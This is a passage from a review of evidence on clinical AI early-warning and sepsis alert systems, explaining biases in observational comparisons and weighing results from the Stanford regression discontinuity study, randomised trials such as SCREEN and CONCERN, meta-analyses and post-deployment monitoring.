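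Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use, three of them non-randomised. They rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias from confounding and the Kaiser and COMPOSER studies at moderate risk, explaining that "clinician responsiveness is not randomly distributed".

### Why some alerts get a faster answer

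Comparisons of answered and unanswered alerts are subject to the same confounding as studies of antibiotic timing. A doctor can confirm an alert within minutes when the infection is obvious, but may dismiss it or leave it unanswered when a frail patient's symptoms could have several causes. The frail patient is more likely to die, however the doctor responds to the alert.

The TREWS team's own data contain this pattern. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a septic patient who lacked the key symptoms or who was severely ill in other ways. In one set of 2,463 septic patients whose alerts they assessed within three hours, they dismissed the alerts for 712, or 29%. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight, and were slower to assess an alert if there had been many in the previous day. A patient who arrives when staff have time to answer an alert probably gets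 better care in other ways too.

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 septic patients set off an alert that has no effect on whether they survive. Of these patients, 600 have clear cases; 10% of them die, and clinicians answer 80% of their alerts. The other 400 have complicated cases; 25% of them die, and clinicians answer 40% of their alerts.

| | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 48 deaths among 480 | 12 deaths among 120 |
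| Complicated cases | 40 deaths among 160 | 60 deaths among 240 |
| All patients | 88 deaths among 640 (13.8%) | 72 deaths among 360 (20%) |

Mortality is 31% lower among the answered patients, even though 160 people would have died with or without the alert.

Adjustment would remove the gap if the records showed which cases were complicated, because the death rates within each row are the same. Suppose instead that half of the complicated cases look clear in the records. The doctor can tell that something is odd, but the vital signs and lab results don't show it. Among the 800 patients who now look like clear cases, 12.1% of those whose alerts were answered die, compared with 17.5% of those whose alerts were not. Adjustment then removes less than a third of the apparent benefit, even though all of it is spurious. The remaining gap, averaged over all 1,000 patients, is 4.3 points, which is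 bigger than the one in the TREWS study.

### Living long enough to get an answer

A patient also has to survive until a clinician answers the alert to be counted in the answered group. Anyone who dies first goes into the unanswered group, however good the staff are. Statisticians call this survival-time bias or immortal time bias, because nobody in the answered group can have died during the wait.

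In a hypothetical group of 1,010 patients, 10 die before anyone has opened their alert. Clinicians answer 600 of the other 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, and 12% of patients die both among those 600 and among the remaining 400. Mortality is then 12% among the answered patients (72 of 600) and 14.1% among the unanswered (58 of 410, including the 10 early deaths), again with no true effect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by counting deaths from three hours after the alert and excluding anyone who died sooner. The problem probably explains little of the TREWS result, since few of these patients are likely to have died within three hours. It matters much more in studies that allow days for a response.

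### Coin flips that seem to save lives

In a critique of the TREWS study, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, produced a similar gap without any alert system. They took the records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at UC San Diego and at Grady Hospital in Atlanta, and did the following:

1. From the time a patient reached triage, they flipped a virtual coin repeatedly and recorded an "alert" at the first head.
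2. If the patient already had a lactate result above 1 at that moment, they put the patient in the "answered" group with a probability of 60%.
3. They put everyone else in the "unanswered" group.

Among septic patients who got their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the imaginary alert, 3.3% of the answered group and 6.4% of the unanswered group died in San Diego. In Atlanta, 3.6% and 5.1% died. The answered group also got antibiotics sooner. In San Diego, their median time was 2.2 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for the unanswered group.

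A coin flip simulated on a computer years later can't have affected whether patients survived. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so a patient who already had a result was closer to treatment. Adjusting for age, sex, existing illnesses, lactate level, signs of inflammation and organ failure did not remove the gap. It disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether a patient had a lactate result, which they say Adams's team had not done.

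This exercise doesn't show how large the bias was in the TREWS study. Under Nemati's rule, whether a doctor answers an alert depends on a single blood test, and no real doctor responds to alerts that way. The TREWS team similarly objected that the critique's assumptions about clinicians are unrealistic and don't fit the study's data. Still, the exercise shows that a large false benefit can remain after the usual adjustments. Adjusting for the lactate test as well would not fully solve the problem, because a doctor's suspicion may come from how a patient looks or breathes, which may not be in the record.

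A different comparison group could even reverse the result. Nemati and colleagues point out that septic patients TREWS never flagged had lower unadjusted mortality than patients whose alerts were answered. The patients the model missed were probably less ill, so this difference doesn't show that the alerts caused deaths. But it is hard to reject this comparison and accept the one between answered and unanswered alerts without an argument about why the groups differ.

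### What can be said for the TREWS result

The TREWS team's data on who assessed alerts promptly give the study some support. Facts about the clinician best predicted a prompt assessment. Clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely to assess an alert within three hours, as were those who had recently used the system. The time of day and the number of recent alerts also mattered, but apart from age over 70, the patient's characteristics made no clear difference. If the response depends mostly on which clinician is on duty, the comparison is closer to a random one.

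This argument addresses only whether a clinician assessed the alert in time. The mortality analysis also required the clinician to agree that the patient had sepsis, and agreement did depend on the patient. Adding that requirement widened the gap in antibiotic timing. Doctors ordered antibiotics 1.1 hours sooner for septic patients whose alerts they assessed promptly, whatever they decided. The difference was 1.85 hours when alerts they promptly confirmed were compared with those they dismissed or did not assess. Doctors naturally order antibiotics faster for patients they think have sepsis.

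The TREWS study's result also fits earlier research, but that research is open to the same confounding, so the two estimates could agree because they share a bias. Some observational studies have found that mortality rises by 7–9% with each hour that antibiotics are delayed. At that rate, giving them 1.85 hours sooner would reduce deaths by about 12–15%, not far short of the 18.7% in the TREWS study. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* warns that such analyses often adjust for few differences between patients and combine septic shock with milder sepsis.

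People on both sides have money at stake. The TREWS paper discloses that Johns Hopkins had licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, a company founded by the senior author, Suchi Saria, and that Saria and the university were entitled to revenue from it. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a San Diego start-up, and Shashikumar also worked on the COMPOSER study. Readers can check the critique's argument without trusting either side. Adams's team agreed that large randomised trials were needed to confirm the team's findings.

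TREWS may still work, and this design could miss a real benefit. If the training and the alerts made clinicians quicker to recognise sepsis in everyone, mortality would fall in both groups and the gap between them might not change. The design could also make a harm look like a benefit. If false alarms kept doctors away from the patients whose alerts they hadn't answered, more of those patients would die, and the answered group would look better by comparison.

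### Letting the score choose the groups

An alert threshold divides patients in a way that staff can't easily influence. At Stanford Hospital, an alert went out when a patient reached 65 out of 100 on Epic's Deterioration Index, which combines 31 measurements. Suppose one patient's score peaks at 64.7 and another's at 65.2. Only the second patient's team gets an alert, even though the two patients are about equally ill and a pulse reading taken a minute later might have reversed their order.

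A regression discontinuity study uses many such near-ties. Comparing everyone above 65 with everyone below it would be useless, because a patient at 90 is much sicker than a patient at 30. Researchers instead fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to the outcomes of patients above it, and measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

effect = (expected outcome as the score approaches 65 from above) − (expected outcome as it approaches 65 from below).

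Without an alert, the risk of a bad outcome should rise smoothly across the threshold of 65, since patients' health doesn't change abruptly there. A sudden drop at the threshold suggests the alert helped. Patients above it count as alerted whether or not anyone responded, so the design avoids the main problem with the TREWS comparison.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 adults on four general medical units at Stanford between January 2021 and November 2022. After each alert, the patient's nurse and doctor were asked to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The main outcome was whether the patient had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

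The estimate comes from the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Intensive care transfer alone | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |
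| Any of the above, including death | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |

Only the main outcome is statistically significant at the usual level, and only narrowly. Most of the reduction seems to come from fewer intensive care transfers. The estimate for deaths is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

### How far to trust the Stanford result

The result depends on how many patients are included. A wider window around the threshold brings in more patients, which reduces the role of chance, but those patients are less alike, and the estimate depends more on whether straight lines describe their risk well. A standard formula picked a window of 6.09 points, which gave an even bigger reduction of 11.9. Gallo's team used seven points because an outlier seemed to be distorting the narrower window, and this choice made the estimated benefit smaller. With windows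 wider than nine points, the estimates still showed a reduction, but the intervals included zero.

The other checks are reassuring. Patients' scores did not cluster on one side of 65, as they might if staff were manipulating them, and there was no significant jump in age or existing illness at the threshold. The most persuasive check used patients on the same units before the launch and patients on other units without alerts. The software scored these patients too, but ward staff did not see the scores. If something other than the alert caused the drop at 65, these patients should have shown a drop too. The estimate for them was a rise of 2.7 points (−3.7 to 9.1), which is compatible with no change.

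A patient's score changes all the time, and Gallo and colleagues used the highest score of the stay, up to the first bad event. This is a problem because that score can depend on what staff did after the alert. Suppose a patient would have reached 80 without treatment, but prompt treatment stops the rise at 67. This very sick patient is then just above the threshold and makes the alerted group look worse. The researchers therefore expected any such bias to hide a benefit.

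Alerts could also have the opposite effect if they led staff to treat patients on the ward for longer before transferring them. Some scores would then climb past 72, and those transfers would fall outside the window. The researchers found little delay between patients' first score above the threshold and their highest score, so neither problem is likely to be large.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the plan for evaluating the Stanford system, reports that staff would be told a flagged patient had a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response call or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. A drop of 10.4 percentage points is about half of that 20% risk, although the study counted events over the whole stay. Halving the risk would be a remarkably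 large effect for a short meeting and a checklist. When a small study only just reaches statistical significance, its estimate is often too large, so the true effect here is probably closer to the small end of the interval.

### What a transfer to intensive care means

Doctors decide when to transfer patients, and alerts are meant to influence those decisions, so a transfer doesn't always mean that a patient got worse. If an alert leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care six hours earlier, in time to prevent a cardiac arrest, the patient benefits, but a study that counts transfers as bad outcomes records a failure. A rise or fall in transfers therefore doesn't show whether an alert system saves lives.

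Transfers to intensive care at Stanford appear to have fallen, as one would hope if early treatment on the ward was keeping patients stable. But the fall could have another explanation. According to Holdsworth and colleagues, the checklist asked the team to review the patient's code status, meaning whether the patient wants resuscitation. A frail patient who discusses this with a doctor may decide against intensive care. That may be the right decision, but it reduces transfers without preventing deterioration.

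The checklist also suggested consulting critical care specialists. If a specialist has already seen the patient, and the nurse and doctor have just met to make a plan, staff have less reason to call the rapid response team. The patient might get much the same care as before, with one fewer event in the data.

Deaths don't have this ambiguity, but far fewer patients die than move to intensive care, so a study of 963 patients provides little evidence about them. The researchers could have learned more from events that don't depend on a doctor's decision, such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure, or from the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital.

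### Only near the threshold

Even a perfect regression discontinuity study estimates the effect only for patients close to the cut-off. At Stanford, 771 patients reached the cut-off of 65, and 350 of them scored within seven points of it. If the 10.4-percentage-point estimate applied to all 350, the alerts would have prevented about 36 patients from having one of the counted events in 22 months. We don't know whether the alerts helped the other 421, whose scores went higher. Staff may already have recognised that a patient scoring 85 was in trouble, so the alert might have added nothing.

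The result also depends on what happens to patients just below the alert threshold. If a nurse leaves a patient who scores 64 to attend a meeting about one who scores 66, the first patient may do worse because of the alert. The study would then count the harm to the first patient as extra benefit to the second.

In Stanford's own test of the model, a threshold of 65 caught only 20% of rapid response calls and unplanned intensive care transfers 6 to 18 hours ahead. A hospital might lower the threshold to 50 to catch more of them, but the extra alerts would be about patients who are less likely to deteriorate, and would take up more of the nurses' time. The hospital couldn't assume that the Stanford estimate holds for those patients, but it could repeat the study at the new threshold.

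## Randomised trials of alerts

In a randomised trial, researchers assign alerts to patients or wards at random. The result therefore applies to everyone who reaches the alert threshold, not only those who score close to it. Neither a doctor's suspicion nor a hospital's readiness for new software can influence who is in which group. If both groups are in hospital at the same time, a mild winter or a new treatment should affect them equally.

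Several of these trials also run the software for the control group, but without showing clinicians the alerts. Researchers can then compare the flagged patients in the two groups, as in the Kaiser study, without relying on a diagnosis that the alert may have influenced.

### What chance can't fix

In a trial that randomises individual patients, an alert for one patient may remind the doctor to consider sepsis in another whose alert is hidden. The trial would then underestimate the effect of alerts. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because many doctors work on several wards.

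Patients also move between wards. SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals, counted each patient under the first ward they entered, even if they later moved to a ward with the opposite assignment. This preserves the randomisation but reduces the difference in exposure to alerts between the groups. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients in the alert group and 12% in the control group, where alerts were supposed to be hidden. If an alert helps only when a nurse acknowledges it, the measured effect would be about 60% of the effect of acknowledging every alert.

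Randomising wards also costs information, because patients on the same ward tend to be alike and share the same staff. In a simple ward-randomised trial, the number of patients has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 10,000 whom researchers randomise one by one.

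Deaths are rare enough that even a big trial can miss a worthwhile benefit. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, explain how the SCREEN team chose its target of 65,250 patients. In past records, 18.3% of ward patients would have set off the alert, and 8.16% of those patients died. The team assumed that 90% of these deaths were among patients with sepsis, so 1.34% of all ward patients would have both set off the alert and died with sepsis. If alerts halved those deaths, overall mortality would fall by 0.67 percentage points, from 3.13% to 2.46%.

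Halving the deaths is a very optimistic assumption. If alerts prevented 15% of them, overall mortality would fall by only 0.2 points. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so SCREEN would have needed more than 700,000 to detect this one. Arabi's team cites two earlier trials of sepsis alerts in intensive care, which had 442 and 417 patients. Neither found a difference in deaths, but trials that small had little chance of detecting a realistic one.

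### SCREEN and the effect of calendar time

SCREEN, the trial of qSOFA-based alerts that the sepsis guideline panel cited, tested a simple rule rather than machine learning. The software gave a patient one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more, and any reduction in alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. The nurse received a message to tell the doctor, the doctor received one to record whether the patient had sepsis, and the nurse in charge received a notification on a handheld device. Staff also had training before the alerts were switched on in their ward, and managers could see how quickly each ward responded.

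It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which all wards start without the system and switch to it at randomly ordered times. In the first period, which lasted two months, alerts were hidden on all 45 wards. Five wards switched to visible alerts at the start of each later period, until all 45 had them in the tenth. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021.

Of the 29,442 patients on wards with alerts, 937 (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 (3.1%) of the 30,613 on wards without them. Although these raw death rates were almost equal, the adjusted relative risk was 0.85 (interval 0.77 to 0.93), a 15% reduction on wards with alerts.

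Such a gap can arise because a stepped-wedge trial introduces the alerts in stages, so periods with alerts tend to come later. This trial's schedule had 45 wards and ten periods, making 450 "ward-periods", half of them with alerts. The first three periods covered six months and ended in March 2020, just as Covid-19 was arriving in Saudi Arabia. Those months included more than half of the ward-periods without alerts (120 of 225), compared with 15 of the 225 with alerts. Patients in the alert group were therefore much more likely to be in hospital during the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had Covid on admission, against 5.2% of the control group.

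The following invented figures use SCREEN's schedule, with 100 patients in every ward-period. The pandemic raises mortality from 2.4% to 3.5%, and alerts reduce it by about 15% at all times.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | 288 deaths among 12,000 (2.4%) | 31 deaths among 1,500 (2.1%) |
| From April 2020 | 368 deaths among 10,500 (3.5%) | 625 deaths among 21,000 (3.0%) |
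| Whole trial | 656 deaths among 22,500 (2.9%) | 656 deaths among 22,500 (2.9%) |

The crude comparison misses the benefit completely, because most of the patients with alerts came at the worse time. To recover it, researchers compare wards with and without alerts in the same period, and also compare each ward with its own past after allowing for the general trend. A basic model for this is

log(risk of death) = ward effect + period effect + *b* × (1 with alerts, 0 without),

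and the relative risk is e^*b*. An adjusted figure is therefore the right one to look at in a stepped-wedge trial, and the equal crude rates are not evidence that the alerts failed.

The adjusted figure, though, is only as accurate as the model's estimate of the pandemic's effect. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues expected Covid wards to be over-represented in the alert group, and planned to adjust for whether each ward was a Covid ward. A single adjustment treats Covid wards as equally dangerous throughout the trial. But Covid treatment improved during 2020, while more wards were switching on their alerts, so some of that improvement could be counted as an effect of the alerts.

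The plan also treats differences between periods as random effects, which pulls estimates for unusual periods towards the average. The model may therefore not fully adjust for a sharp rise or fall in mortality. For this reason, statisticians more often estimate the level of each period in a stepped-wedge trial freely. The error could make the alerts look more or less beneficial than they were. If the model removed too little of the pandemic's effect, the true benefit would be larger than 15%.

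The changes in treatment look small for such a benefit. The adjusted result corresponds to one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 avoided in the alert group. Among flagged patients, 81% in the alert group got new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72% in the control group, a difference of about 370 people. Intravenous fluids were given within 12 hours to 14% and 7% respectively, a difference of about 330 people. For the extra antibiotics alone to prevent 143 deaths, they would have had to save more than one in three of the additional people who got them. Quicker treatment and closer observation may account for some of the benefit. But the guideline panel reported fewer deaths even among patients without sepsis, which could also be a sign that the model's estimate of the trend was wrong.

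SCREEN is still better evidence than a before-after study, because wards launched the alerts in random order and most periods included wards with and without them. But its narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the statistical model adjusted incorrectly for the pandemic.

### The harms that came with the benefit

Alerts lead to more tests and treatment, and SCREEN is one of the few trials large enough to look for any resulting harm. A "code blue" is an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. Kidney replacement therapy is dialysis or a similar treatment, and *Clostridioides difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

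| Outcome in SCREEN | With alerts | Without alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code blue call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
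| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |

If all the adjusted figures are right, the alerts prevented about 143 deaths but also led to roughly 210 more patients starting kidney replacement therapy, 57 more code blue calls and 43 more *C. difficile* infections. Most people would accept these increases in exchange for fewer deaths, but hospitals won't know they are making that trade-off if they hear only about the deaths.

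The *C. difficile* result is the easiest to explain, because more of the flagged patients got antibiotics. Arabi's team also cites an earlier observational study in which antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections both rose after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert. But the two groups in SCREEN had almost the same number of antibiotic-free days, and drug-resistant bacteria became less common, so the evidence for overtreatment is mixed.

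It is harder to explain why emergency calls rose by a quarter while deaths fell. Staff on alert wards may have called for help sooner, or resuscitated more patients successfully. Covid is another possible explanation, since it can damage the kidneys and stop the heart. If the adjustment left the alert group looking too ill, the trial overstated these harms and understated the fall in deaths; the opposite mistake would have had the opposite effects. Anyone who accepts the fall in deaths because of the adjustment, but attributes the rises to the pandemic, has to explain why the adjustment worked for deaths and not for the other outcomes.

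### CONCERN and the deaths it counted

CONCERN is a machine-learning model that looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes, even before the patient's vital signs change. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's nurses and doctors can see.

Researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to show the icon or carry on as usual. NEJM Clinician reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it. Columbia University, where the lead researcher works, announced in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the tool had cut the risk of death by over 35%. Patients in units using CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

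The death rates of 0.55% and 0.95% leave out some deaths because the analysis stopped at a patient's first bad event, as Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) explain in their preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Someone who went to intensive care on Monday and died there on Thursday counted as a transfer, not a death. The rates come from 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays and 265 among 27,869, counting only deaths with no earlier transfer, cardiac arrest or sepsis on record.

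More transfers therefore mean fewer countable deaths, even if nobody lives longer. The extra transfers probably don't explain the whole result, though. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 countable deaths, but it had 505 and 181. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died later, they would account for less than half of the difference of 133 deaths.

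Two other features of the trial favour CONCERN. By chance, 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, and the researchers counted each death in the unit where the patient died. The reduction was still 36% after they adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but patients in one intensive care unit can be much sicker than those in another. The researchers also left out patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to palliative care before any bad event, which creates the same problem as in the CHARTWatch study if a red icon prompted some of those decisions. Counting all deaths by the unit where each patient started would resolve much of the uncertainty.

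### How a poor predictor can speed up care

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland. It included 598 patients whose sepsis score crossed the threshold between August and December 2019. For 285 of them, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist got a message. For the other 313, the computer only recorded the alert. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for patients with visible alerts and 3.0 hours for the others.

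The model was the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had missed two-thirds of septic patients in the Michigan test. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a talk to Ohio hospitals, describes the same design, training data and vendor accuracy figures.

Part of the explanation is that MetroHealth set the model an easier task. It used the alerts only in the emergency department, and checked whether they identified patients with a suspected infection who died or spent at least three days in intensive care. By that standard, a silent nine-month test gave a sensitivity of 89.5%, a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27%. The alert came before antibiotics in 54% of cases, where it could have led to earlier treatment.

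The alert also notified pharmacists, which can speed up treatment even if the model predicts poorly. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order can push the patient's score over the threshold. The resulting alert gives the doctor no new information, but it lets the pharmacist start getting the drug ready. In the trial, the median time from ordering antibiotics to giving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The time from alert to order also fell, from 1.4 to 0.6 hours, so the alert probably prompted some doctors too.

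The Michigan and MetroHealth results are compatible. The Michigan researchers tested whether the model finds sepsis before doctors do, while the MetroHealth team tested whether a shared alert gets patients treated faster. A hospital without a pharmacist to receive the alert should not expect the same gain. The MetroHealth trial also doesn't show that the model was needed, since an alert triggered by the blood culture order might have worked as well.

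Patients with visible alerts also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, a median of 24.1 against 22.5. Seventeen of them died within 28 days (6.0%), compared with 31 in the other group (9.9%), a difference that chance could explain. Faster antibiotics may not be the main reason for the extra days, because the correlation between the two was only −0.18, which means timing accounts for about 3% of the variation. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* reports that the team reviewed the data regularly and decided after five months that withholding the alerts would be unethical. If the team ended the trial because the results were encouraging, those results probably exaggerate the benefit, since researchers are more likely to stop when chance has favoured the treatment.

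### Better process, same deaths

Other trials have found improvements in care without a clear fall in deaths. In *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, Kijpaisalratana, Saoraya and colleagues (2024) randomised shifts in a Thai emergency department to use either a machine-learning alert or a conventional rule-based one. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of 256 septic patients in the machine-learning group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 in the rule-based group.

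The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the median time to treatment fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Many patients were probably close to the one-hour mark, where a few minutes can change whether treatment counts as on time. Four minutes is unlikely to save many lives. The same staff may also work both kinds of shift, and Taj's team was concerned that staff already knew which alert was running when they identified patients.

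In a hospital that switched its alert system on and off every seven days, patients were more likely to get the recommended early care in the weeks with alerts (odds ratio 1.42). Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care* reports no significant difference in deaths at 28 days. Many of these patients had negative cultures or stopped antibiotics early, so some of the extra care probably went to people without sepsis.

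In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (June 2026) randomised 66 emergency doctors in San Diego. After a patient went home, a large language model checked the record against the US quality measure for sepsis, and doctors in one group got feedback on what they had missed. Compliance was 82.9% in that group and 70.1% in the other. Deaths among the 301 patients did not differ significantly between the groups.

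Most of that gain may have come from better record-keeping. The biggest difference was in whether patients got the recommended dose of fluid. According to their records, 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the control group did not. That gap of 11.5 percentage points is almost as large as the gap in overall compliance. The researchers call the fluid item "documentation-sensitive", meaning that a doctor can fail it by giving the fluid but not recording it properly.

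### A kidney alert that was right and did not help

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, do not depend on prediction. The software compares a patient's blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and sends an alert when the level has risen by a set amount. Doctors define the condition partly by that rise, so the alert is right almost by definition.

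Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six Yale-affiliated hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, according to the NHS's summary. Physician's Weekly reports that the alerts led to slightly more testing and better documentation. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

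Nobody knows why the alerts' effect on deaths differed between smaller hospitals and university hospitals. Doctors at smaller hospitals may have had less specialist help in responding to alerts, and may have stopped useful drugs or given too much fluid. The difference may also be due to chance, because researchers who examine enough subgroups are likely to find one with a bad result. But the difference in deaths is large, so a small hospital would be unwise to assume that an alert is safe to install because it did no harm at a university hospital.

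Before-after studies had made alerts for acute kidney injury look much better than randomised trials did. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a later trial, lists ten non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better. The three randomised trials up to then found less benefit, and two of them found harm in a subgroup. A meta-analysis of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), found no reduction in deaths with alerts, but it did find less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis.

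An alert based on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, did better. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 patients in which a model used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death and warned the doctor if it was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Because the researchers randomised individual patients, changes over time could not explain this difference.

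In the trial, the benefit was mainly among high-risk patients, whose risk of death was 0.69 times that of similar patients in the control group. This is better seen as support for the result, because those were the patients doctors were warned about, although Taj and colleagues count it as a limitation. The trial is probably the best evidence that a predictive alert can save lives, though it tested a different kind of model from those hospitals use for sepsis.

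### The pooled evidence, by study design

The most favourable summaries of sepsis alerts combine many studies, most of them not randomised. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies that reported deaths and found a relative risk of 0.81. Only one of the 18, the MetroHealth trial, was randomised. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022) reported a relative risk of 0.71, using the pooled result of 30 non-randomised studies as the starting point for interpreting six randomised ones. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, included only randomised trials.

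| Evidence on sepsis alerts | Studies | Risk or odds of death with alerts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: 17 non-randomised studies and MetroHealth | 18 | 0.81 (0.71–0.91) |
| MetroHealth alone, deaths within 28 days | 1 | 0.60 (0.34–1.06) |
| Ein Alshaeba and colleagues: randomised trials up to June 2024 | 7 | 0.84 (0.60–1.18) |
| SCREEN, adjusted | 1 | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |

Removing the 17 non-randomised studies from Kim's meta-analysis leaves only 48 deaths, all from one emergency department. The MetroHealth ratio in the table is based on those deaths, and its interval runs from a two-thirds reduction to a slight increase. Kim's team rated 16 of the 22 studies in its review as having a low risk of bias, which on the scale it used means comparable to a well-run randomised trial. That is generous for studies that compare one year with the next.

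The seven randomised trials don't contradict the other studies, since 0.84 is close to 0.81. With 3,409 patients between them, they were too small to distinguish a useful benefit from none. The results differ more clearly on how quickly patients were treated. Kim's studies found that patients with alerts got antibiotics sooner, but across the four randomised trials that measured this, the average gain was about five minutes, which could be due to chance. If alerts barely speed up treatment, it is hard to see how they could prevent a fifth of deaths.

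Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend screening for sepsis. SCREEN's results, which came out after their search ended, strengthen the case for screening, subject to the doubts about the trial's adjustment. But they support a three-item rule backed by training and feedback, and they don't show that a machine-learning model would do better. No large randomised trial has tested whether the sepsis models that most American hospitals use reduce deaths from all causes compared with ordinary care.

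According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the University of Maryland is testing an automated sepsis score in a stepped-wedge trial, with a start date of February 2026 and main results due after December 2027.

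## Monitoring after deployment, and what regulators and hospitals require

Large trials take years, and hospitals keep their early-warning models running in the meantime. They usually check a running model by recalculating its accuracy on recent patients. But staff act on the alerts, and their actions change the outcomes used to judge whether an alert was correct.

### When a successful alert counts as a false one

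Suppose a deterioration model monitors 10,000 patients over six months and flags 500 of them. Without extra treatment, 100 of the 500 would have a cardiac arrest or another event that the model predicts, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 20%. Staff respond to the alerts and avert 40 of those events. The recorded PPV falls to 12%, or 60 events among 500 flagged patients, because the 40 patients who benefited are counted as false alarms.

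Sensitivity appears to fall too. If the model failed to flag another 60 patients who deteriorated, it found 100 of 160 cases, or 62.5%. In the records, it found only 60 of 120, or 50%.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a prognostic model can become a "victim of its own success". In their example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

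A manager who sees the PPV fall from 20% to 12% can't tell from that figure whether the alerts are working or the model has broken. A new laboratory system that sends results in different units could cause the same fall. If the manager switches the model off, another 40 patients will deteriorate in the next six months.

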